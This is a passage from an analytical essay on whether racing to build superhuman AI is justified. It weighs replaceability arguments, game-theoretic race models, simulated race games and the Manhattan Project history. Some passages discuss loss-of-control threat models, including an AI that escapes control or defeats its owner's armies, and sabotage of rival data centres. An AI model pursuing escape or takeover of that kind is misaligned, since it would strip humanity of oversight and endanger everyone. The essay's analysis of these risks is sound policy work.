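Medicine has faced a similar problem. Jonas (1976), in *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects*, observed that experiments on people borrow a method that physical science had used very effectively on inanimate nature. Unlike inanimate matter, patients can object to an experiment. Freedom of inquiry does not entitle a doctor to try a drug on them without asking, however much the doctor would learn.

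People who only want to understand intelligence also have safer ways to do it. Amii (2022), the Alberta institute that Sutton advises, reported that his goal was to understand intelligence well enough to create or become beings of greater intelligence. We could gain much of that understanding without creating such beings. Researchers can study brains, build small models and work out what happens inside existing systems. They may need to build a superhuman system to answer some questions, but even then a lab could study it under guard without selling access to it.

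Keeping a system in the laboratory would not remove all the danger. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI for several years, is strongly drawn to discovery, but says his doubts about such work led to a personal crisis. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic harm. The atomic bomb would have seemed absurd to anyone who did not know the physics, and he suspects that deeper understanding will reveal similar surprises. If he is right, what people learned from a superhuman system could be enough to make it dangerous.

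### Jonas and the worst outcome

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that technology had made older ethics inadequate because our power to change the world was growing while our ability to foresee the results was shrinking. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he therefore gave bad forecasts priority over good ones. His basic rule, as transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023) translates it, is that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes a blunter version, that we must never gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

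Jonas also recommended a "heuristics of fear". He wanted people to picture the worst results of a new technology vividly enough to be moved by them and act in time. He thought it unfair to mock people for predicting a disaster that never happens, since they predicted it to prevent it. That is reasonable, but it means that a false alarm and a successful warning can look the same afterwards.

Jonas's rule is a very strong reply to the discovery argument. Waiting would delay the discovery by some years, whereas extinction would remove the people who would have enjoyed it. Sutton could answer that our successors would enjoy it instead. Jonas anticipated something close to this when he asked whether our descendants might be content with a life that had lost its dignity. He replied that we should not be guided by our successors' wishes, "which can be of our own making". A designed mind might be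 delighted to have replaced us, but its delight would be a result of its design.

The rule is much less helpful when building and not building both put humanity at risk, because it then forbids both and we have to compare probabilities after all. Good once thought that human survival depended on building the machine, and Torres suggests that a superintelligence might protect us from a lone fanatic with self-replicating nanobots. The rule also needs some standard of plausibility, because people can imagine a way for almost any powerful technology to end the world.

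The most serious reply is that refusing knowledge also harms people. Flexner mentions the discovery of insulin. Had scientists found it ten years later, many diabetics who lived would have died, and nobody would have counted them as victims of caution. If superhuman AI could cure diseases, people will die while we wait for it. Jonas, who disliked the idea that we must improve the human lot no matter what, may have given such people too little weight. But this reply depends on the AI's benefits, so it can't support the claim that the discovery is worth the danger in itself. It also assumes that narrow AI would not find the same cures.

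### "Marconi was inevitable"

Flexner gave Marconi little credit because, as he told Eastman, "Marconi was inevitable." If Marconi had not built a radio, somebody else soon would have. By the same reasoning, a lab that expects superhuman AI to arrive anyway can't take much credit for discovering it, because the lab only makes the discovery happen sooner. The race argument therefore weakens the discovery argument, since the more certain it is that others will build superhuman AI, the less we add to human knowledge by building it ourselves.

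Ordinary people seem to share Flexner's attitude. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked participants about an imaginary village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. If the village has four carpenters, four blacksmiths and only two tailors, the tailor should get the most credit, because the others are easier to replace. Across three experiments, participants held people less responsible when replacing them was easier.

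Those experiments concerned credit for a good outcome, but people treat blame in a similar way. Wu and Gerstenberg cite a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech, in which more participants were willing to kill a mouse for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. A trader can tell himself that someone else would have made the deal. That may explain why he feels less guilty, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the mouse.

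### Glover on making no difference

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover thought this excuse was very hard to refute, even though it looks feeble because a hired killer could also use it. He thought it was especially hard to refute for people who, like him, judge actions mainly by their consequences.

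He first distinguished "I make only a small difference" from "I make no difference at all". He tested the first claim by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid.

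Glover concluded, in what he called the principle of divisibility, that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if the share is too small to notice. The principle applies naturally to AI development, which thousands of engineers and investors may each speed up by an undetectable amount. If the resulting hurry does harm, each of them has done some of it.

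The claim that one's action makes no difference at all is harder to answer. If a candidate is going to win by a thousand votes, one more vote changes nothing, and it doesn't even contribute a small share of the win. People often reply, "What if everybody did that?" Glover thought this reply failed. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that the scientist can describe his action more fully, as taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, the world would contain just as many chemical weapons as before.

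He was also not persuaded by appeals to fairness, because someone who stops pushing a stalled car makes the others push harder, but someone who stays home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes, replies that, for people who care about fairness, leaving the work to others is wrong even if it doesn't make their work harder.

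Glover preferred to look for consequences that the scientist had overlooked. If the scientist refuses the job, he could look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not bother to do. His refusal might make his colleagues think twice, and he could campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects like these can also reinforce themselves, as when a party's poor result persuades more of its voters to give up on it. Glover called these effects spirals. Taking the job and working slowly on purpose would not necessarily help either, because lying all day at work may make it hard for the scientist to stop lying at home.

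These considerations usually count against taking the job, but Glover thought they might favour it if the scientist has no influence, a large family and no hope of other work. In that case he would accept the excuse. He rejected the principle, which he took from Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. He thought that a person who refuses to take part in wrongdoing even when others suffer as a result is too concerned with his own moral purity.

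Glover's view has an uncomfortable result when two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither assassin affected whether he died, and death is not a matter of degree. Glover can condemn them for side effects, such as encouraging other assassins, but most of us think each did something terrible simply by shooting. The case suggests that taking part in a wrong can matter even when it does not affect the outcome. Glover seems to have known how people might abuse his view. His final conclusion, which he joked about hiding at the end of the paper, was that we should sometimes not publicise the cases where the excuse works.

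Replaceability is still relevant. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as an important consideration, even if other things matter too.

### What a replaceable engineer changes

Replacing someone takes time, so a replaceable person usually makes some difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab will finish a superhuman system in 60 months if an engineer joins and in 63 months if she doesn't, because the lab would have to find and train somebody else. Suppose also that the system has a 10% chance of killing everyone if it arrives in month 60, and that each further year of safety research would lower this chance by one percentage point. A three-month delay would then lower it to 9.75%.

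With 8 billion people alive, the 0.25% risk the engineer adds amounts to 20 million expected deaths. If we ignored her replacement, we would blame her for the full 10%, or 800 million. So "someone else will do it" removes 97.5% of the expected deaths we would blame on her, but still leaves 20 million.

The calculation should also count the people who would die waiting for a safe system. Suppose such a system would save 6 million lives a year. Getting it three months earlier would save 1.5 million, or about 1.35 million after allowing for the 10% chance of disaster. On these numbers she should still refuse. Joining would save lives on balance only if a year of safety research lowered the risk by less than about 0.07 percentage points. Someone who thinks researchers can learn little about safety until they have the finished system might well believe the reduction is that small.

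The answer also changes if her replacement would be careless. Suppose her greater care would cut the chance of disaster by half a point. She would then lower the risk by a quarter of a point, even after counting her effect on the schedule, and should take the job. This is the race argument applied to one person, and it has the same weakness, which is that she has to judge her own carefulness and has an interest in the answer.

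### From "eventually" to "now"

The engineer's three months matter because it matters when superhuman AI arrives, which people who call it inevitable often forget. Borretti (2026) points out in *On Inevitability* that almost anything will happen if we wait long enough, including human extinction. That extinction will happen eventually is no reason to bring it about now.

"It will happen eventually" justifies "build it now" only with a further premise, either that the date makes no difference or that sooner is better. Sutton's four steps include neither. He says only that researchers will work out intelligence "eventually". According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades, which gives us that long to prepare if he is right.

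Borretti suggests that any claim of inevitability should specify a number of years, and he denies that superhuman AI is inevitable within ten. Advancing the frontier costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and by his count only two companies, both in the same city, are really doing it. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. Google and Meta would dispute the count, and having few builders doesn't make a halt likely. But it is hard to see how something that depends on a handful of companies could be beyond anyone's control.

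He also answers the usual reasons for thinking that nobody will stop. One is that the money is irresistible. He replies that rich countries have given up valuable technologies before, and that people would not share in the wealth anyway once they had lost control of the machines. Another is that China will go ahead. He replies that if Western leaders can see that superhuman AI would be a catastrophe, Chinese leaders can too. Both answers are less convincing to anyone who doubts that it would be a catastrophe. Chinese leaders might doubt it too, or might not trust the Americans to stop.

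Someone who defends the race to build superhuman AI can agree with Borretti about eternity and still argue that a particular rival will build it within five years and do it worse. That is a better argument because it involves a specific rival and date, and we can look for evidence about both.

### When being replaceable lessens responsibility

The excuse that someone else will do it is strongest when a replacement would start at once and work just as fast and at least as carefully. It is stronger still if the person has no better use for his talents and too little influence for anyone to notice his refusal. A junior technician at a large lab might come close to meeting these conditions, but he would still be responsible for a share of any harm that grows with each contribution, as each bandit is in the example of the stolen beans.

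The argument that someone else will do it is weaker for leading researchers, because the lab would find them harder to replace and their colleagues would notice if they left. It is weaker still for founders. When Altman proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI, it was far from certain that anyone else would have started it. A founder can still argue that the world is better off with his company in the race, but he has to support that claim with more than the existence of competitors.

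## Formal models and simulated races: does trying to be first pay?

Nobody can measure how much the world would gain if a particular founder won the race, or how much it would lose from the extra hurry. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can at least show how rivals with given goals would behave and how dangerous the result would be.

### How competition wears down safety

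*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of how careful the losing teams were.

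A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill decides most races when the maximum skill, µ, is high, but when µ is low, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing only its own choice, every team sets its safety at

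*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, safety is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

Suppose both teams start with complete safety and one cuts its safety by a percentage point. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which is worth about 0.01. It loses only about 0.005 from the added danger, because that danger matters only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The team gains more than it loses, so its rival copies the cut, and both keep cutting. They stop when safety reaches one half. By then half of all victories end in disaster, so another percentage point of winning chance is worth only about 0.005, which no longer exceeds the loss from the added danger. Each team's expected value is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

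When the teams know everyone's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If the leader's capability is 0.8 and the second team's is 0.5, then with full enmity (*e* = 1) the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the second team has less reason to take risks, so the leader can choose a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

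This result supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead gives the leader time to make its systems safe. But the model assigns capabilities to teams at random, whereas a country has to work for its lead, and its rival may respond by working harder.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the overall chance of disaster by averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
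|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if µ < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ), where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1 |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

Putting in some numbers gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
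|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and so does a technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

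More surprisingly, ignorance is always safest. The three researchers thought that ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier labs now publish their models' scores on shared tests, so they know far more about one another. Secrecy might restore some ignorance, but it would also make it harder for the labs to trust one another enough to agree.

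This model takes the inevitability premise for granted, since someone always builds the AI, but its formulas can still show what happens when another competitor joins, as Altman proposed to do in 2015. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, with µ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, both will be completely safe, and an outsider with the same enmity can expect a payoff of 0.5 by staying out. If the outsider joins, all three teams lower their safety to two thirds, which creates a one-in-three chance of disaster. The newcomer now has a one-in-three chance of coming first, but its expected payoff falls to 0.44.

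With these numbers, joining the race is worthwhile only when enmity is above 0.6, meaning that a founder thinks a rival's success is worth less than 40% of his own. Other numbers would move the threshold, but the founder's opinion of his rivals would still determine whether he should join.

The models' results also depend heavily on who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues gave every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, so careful teams suffer as much as the careless one. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, a developer who ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback in which it alone loses what it has gained. This fits a company that releases a faulty product well, but a superhuman AI that escaped control would hurt everyone.

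### When racing stops being the best choice

People who say the race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this a central tenet of the case for racing and disputes it. The alternative is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

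*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, shows that the chance of disaster determines which game the two sides are playing. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to us, losing it is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −90 to both sides. Let *q* be the chance that whoever wins loses control of the AI. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. Our expected payoffs are then:

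| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 0 | −10(1 − *q*) − 90*q* |
| **We build** | 10(1 − *q*) − 90*q* | −90*q* |

If the rival builds, we do better by building too, because the chance of disaster is the same either way and we might win. If the rival pauses, building is better only when 10(1 − *q*) exceeds 90*q*, that is, when *q* is below 10%. At 5%, building alone is worth 5 and pausing is worth 0, so we are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone is worth −10, so we would rather pause as long as the rival does.

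In general, the threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the size of the loss from disaster. It is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad.

The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who defends the race. He had argued that nuclear deterrence works because countries can build weapons without using them, whereas building a superhuman AI and using it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so he thought nobody should hold back unless the chance of disaster was "well north of 50%". The post answers that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. This is correct, because the −10 for losing applies only if the rival builds, and in that case we would build anyway.

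But Ash's worry still matters, because we can't be certain what the rival will do. When the chance of disaster is 20%, pausing is our best choice only if we think the rival is less than 56% likely to build. That figure would fall to 33% if losing were worth −40 instead of −10. If losing stayed at −10 but the chance of disaster were 12%, just above the threshold, it would fall to 19%. So an agreement can be in both sides' interests and still fail because neither trusts the other enough.

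The payoffs also differ from person to person. A reader commenting on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that for one powerful person, getting superhuman AI quickly might mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Such a person could rationally accept a risk that would be far from worth taking for his grandchildren.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion, arguing that the race goes on because a catastrophe would hit both sides and so cancels out of their calculations, leaving the fear of coming second to dominate. In the table above, the risk does cancel out if the rival builds, because −90*q* appears whether we build or pause. If the rival pauses, the danger exists only if we build, so it counts in full. The conclusion therefore depends on the rival building whatever we do, which is the inevitability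 premise again.

Real rivals are also rarely equally advanced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, and assumes that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both fear it too little, both race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause if the other will. The leader may also pause while the other state keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake, which is the case that race advocates worry about.

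Roussel and colleagues also found that pausing makes sense more often when the winner's advantage is smaller and when nobody is sure that superhuman AI is possible. They concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, though they think growing fear of losing control is creating more room for one. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

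Models can look more precise than their assumptions justify. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares three labs racing with three labs under a common rule. It assumes that racing brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from forecasters who expect full-speed development to be very dangerous, and finds that the common rule lowers this to 5.8%. If the assumed chance is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the benefit of coordinating shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Coordinating is well worth it in both cases, but any doubt about the assumed risk of racing also applies to the size of the benefit.

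### Grace's case that AI need not be an arms race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made the argument about changing incentives before most of these papers appeared. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) started with an ordinary arms race in which building weapons costs 1 and the side with more weapons takes everything the other side owns, worth 10. A side that builds alone gains 9, so each side builds. She then supposed that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. A side that builds alone now loses 11, so it makes no sense to build, even to get ahead of a rival.

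Her third game lies halfway between these two, with a 50% chance that building destroys everything. A side that builds alone now loses 1, each side loses 6 if both build, and a side that holds back while the other builds loses 10. Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. On her numbers, this becomes the best strategy once the chance of destruction passes 45%. She stresses that she made the numbers up, and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. She argues that nobody should assume we are in an arms race without checking.

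Grace also reports her friends' arguments for racing. One was that if there is even a small chance of survival, and our side would do slightly better with the future, racing is worthwhile because the whole future is at stake. When she suggested working on safety instead and sharing the results, they answered that the other side might not use the research, and might have worse values or make foolish ones permanent.

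She built a spreadsheet to test these replies. In one example, the rival spends everything on speed, an unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival is somewhat more likely than we are to waste the future. If we spend everything on safety, we give up any chance of winning, but the rival gets half the benefit of our work. She found that we should still spend everything on safety, because a rival's victory that we had made safer would be worth more than a careless victory of our own. The result depends heavily on the rival using our research, so a government that kept its best safety work secret would lose this benefit.

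Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the companies' racing doesn't show that racing is in their interests. This is her answer to the common objection that they are obviously racing and say so themselves. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. In TIME in 2023, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One of them thinks he should sprint because Bob might, and he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

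This is a good reply to someone who thinks racing must be rational because clever people are doing it, but it is less help to someone who knows a rival is already racing. In a stag hunt, racing is the best response to a rival who races, even if the rival does so by mistake. Grace accepts that waiting for such a rival may make no sense, but thinks both sides could still stop if they talked to each other. Game theory can't show whether they could, because that depends on the particular companies and governments.

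### Would the winner be in charge?

All the games above give the winner a prize. Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 to mean a lead big enough for "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that race advocates rarely argue separately for the four claims they need: that an AI can give a superpower this kind of lead, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough for the attempt to be worthwhile, and that trying is still its best choice once China reacts.

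He mainly doubts that the United States could get there in time. It was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to impose its will on any of them. He also mentions the few dozen or few hundred people of North Sentinel Island, who have driven off every attempt to make contact with only stone-age technology. The failed wars are more relevant than the island, which is a weak example because outsiders have little to gain from conquering it. Race advocates reply that recursive self-improvement could produce a far larger lead than any country has ever had. They may be right, but nobody yet knows how fast such a process would go or where it would stop.

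If the lead were large but not decisive, the United States might gain bargaining power, or the chance to win a war with heavy losses. Mateusz thinks the two powers could also end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with dangerous new weapons on both sides. An AI could still threaten humanity without giving either country control over the other.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants that superhuman AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this makes racing for it extremely dangerous. To provide that advantage, the AI would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to catch up, and it would have to remove their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed rival who saw this coming would have good reason to attack the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike that it hoped would not start a full war.

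They see only three ways for a country to race without running this risk. Its rivals might not realize what superhuman AI could do, in which case there would be no race. It might keep its project secret, which is hard when the project needs enormous buildings and huge amounts of electricity. Or its rivals might not attack because they thought they could still win, but they would think so only if the race were close. This result is awkward for Aschenbrenner, because a lead big enough to leave time for safety would also be big enough to provoke an attack.

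Keeping control of the AI would also be hard. A sudden leap in ability leaves little time to develop ways to control it, and an AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's. Even if the AI obeyed, the few people who commanded it would have enough power to overthrow their own government and end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

Race advocates can reply that their case doesn't require the winner to be able to dominate the world. Being second might be bad enough if the winner had better weapons and a richer economy. This is a reasonable position, and a sudden attack would be less likely under this weaker assumption. But it gives up the main reason for accepting a risk of extinction, because countries have lived with stronger rivals before.

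Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, holding back together is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Agreement looks harder in the table above, where the threshold was 44% with a 20% chance of disaster.

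Another of their examples shows how a sensible country might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superhuman AI, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought China's chance of success below 10%.

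The two authors think inspectors could manage this because a project to build superhuman AI would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial work. That now looks doubtful. Frontier labs use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train better models, so inspectors could see a data center without knowing what was running inside it. This overlap is also why Zuckerberg could ask the labs to shift computing power from one use to the other.

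*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that countries would disable a rival's project before it finished, without waiting for an agreement, because the project would threaten them whether or not the rival kept control of its AI. The authors call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They expect that an American crash programme would typically end in extreme escalation, and that the worst foreseeable outcome is everyone's death. Wang has therefore argued against a national race while taking part in a commercial one at Meta.

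According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or tampering that spoils a model, and go as far as destroying data centres. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it. Rivals might not detect a software breakthrough until it was too late, and a false alarm might lead them to bomb a harmless project. Race advocates can also doubt that any country would risk nuclear war over a data centre. But even the suspicion that a country might take that risk would add to existing tensions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

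Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it is a mistake to argue about who should win the race, because the winner's good intentions would make no difference. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they say that developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend. Humanity would normally learn this through a lot of trial and error, they say, but it would get no second chance after a serious error with superhuman AI. They consider AI developers worse prepared than the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected their safety manuals but at least had them, and whose reactor was well understood.

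Yudkowsky and Soares put the table's chance of disaster close to 100%, which makes winning worth almost nothing to anyone. If they are right, the race argument fails completely. But their case depends on how hard alignment is, and someone who thinks careful developers have a fair chance of success will still care who builds the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that being more careful than a rival doesn't help if both fall far short of what the task requires.

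### What people did in simulated races

Formal models leave out pride, suspicion and misunderstanding. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people play the leaders of an AI race. They draw on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

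Four teams usually play two governments, typically the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two other actions, such as passing a law or launching a cyberattack. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

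In the simulations, races between companies almost always developed when research was public. Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it a low priority themselves. Espionage was widespread, and teams signed agreements to slow down while secretly carrying on. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it, much as Katzke and Futerman would expect. Last-minute negotiations usually failed, and when teams reached a hasty agreement, some often broke it.

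Often several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so there was no single winner. Each team then rolled for safety, and the game ended badly if even one system was unsafe. If two systems each have an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 64%. Armstrong and colleagues counted only the winner's precautions, so their formulas would understate the danger of such a tie.

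Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate. Players had the best chance when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on ways to check one another. Even then, a dice roll usually determined whether the AI was safe.

These games are useful for discovering what can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is. The designers set out partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and they wrote rules under which teams can always build the dangerous AI. Players who order an airstrike also know that no one will really be hurt. The facilitators who judged the players' actions had helped design the game, and they also wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied heavily on memory for the rest. They did not run a controlled experiment, such as letting only some groups inspect their rivals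 and comparing how often groups raced with and without inspections.

The experience made the facilitators more worried about war between the racing countries and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western states could keep governing themselves. They now regard such a guarantee, covering both democratic and non-democratic governments, as critical. It would give the losing side less to fear, which corresponds to lower enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and µ = 1, halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

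## Historical cases of technology races and of technologies held back

Governments have raced to build dangerous technologies, but people have also sometimes turned down a technology they could have had, which makes the race argument's inevitability premise much weaker. Being first has not usually given a country a lasting lead, which weakens the premise that the first to succeed shapes the outcome.

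### The atomic bomb

All five major powers in the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb, so *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) calls the bomb's development "something of a natural experiment". The idea behind the bomb was nearly impossible to suppress. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military uses. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split. After the news spread, three other physicists each thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Szilard asked them to keep quiet, but a French team published its results. By the end of April 1939 Germany had a secret nuclear project.

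The idea of an atomic bomb may have been inevitable by 1939, but building one was much harder, and it was not inevitable that anyone would do so by 1945. At its peak the American project employed about one American in a thousand, and separating the right kind of uranium took some 60% of the budget. Nobody else made a comparable effort. Japan had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet Union in 1943 had about 20 scientists. Even the Americans lost years to a badly run committee. A physicist from the British programme eventually flew over to ask why nobody had answered an important British report, and found that the committee's head had filed it without showing it to his scientists. According to Ord, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the following three years as in the previous three.

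The Americans hurried because they feared a German bomb. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German project, and his warning supported his own request for faster work. Around the same time, German leaders decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war.

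Until then the two countries had been in similar positions, so the fear was reasonable, but it was slow to fade. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not rely on this while any doubt remained. In November 1944 an intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, pointing out that this was eight months before the first American test. The American project continued, and the United States used the bomb on Japan, which had no atomic bomb to deter.

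Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the bomb project because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) reprints this reasoning from Rotblat's own account, *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). In that account, Rotblat also recalled his shock when Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

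Rotblat also wondered why others who had feared a German bomb stayed. The reason they gave him most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists at the laboratory had no moral qualms and were happy to let others decide how to use their work. Many of these people had come to Los Alamos because of the race with Germany, but when that reason no longer applied, they stayed for one much closer to discovery for its own sake.

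Rotblat's departure was probably less simple than he made it sound. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports a biographer's argument that the British partly pushed him out, because he had kept his Polish citizenship when they wanted only British subjects on their team. Rotblat warned readers that he had left out personal matters. His colleagues' reasons for staying matter more here, although he was recalling those reasons forty years later.

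In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, about a tenth of the American number.

Governments can also underestimate a rival. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, came almost four years before American experts expected it, according to Houghton, who studied American atomic intelligence. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, and *nuclear espionage and ai governance* concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviets' work. The American race against Germany, which had dropped out, thus produced a design that the Soviet Union copied.

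### The hydrogen bomb

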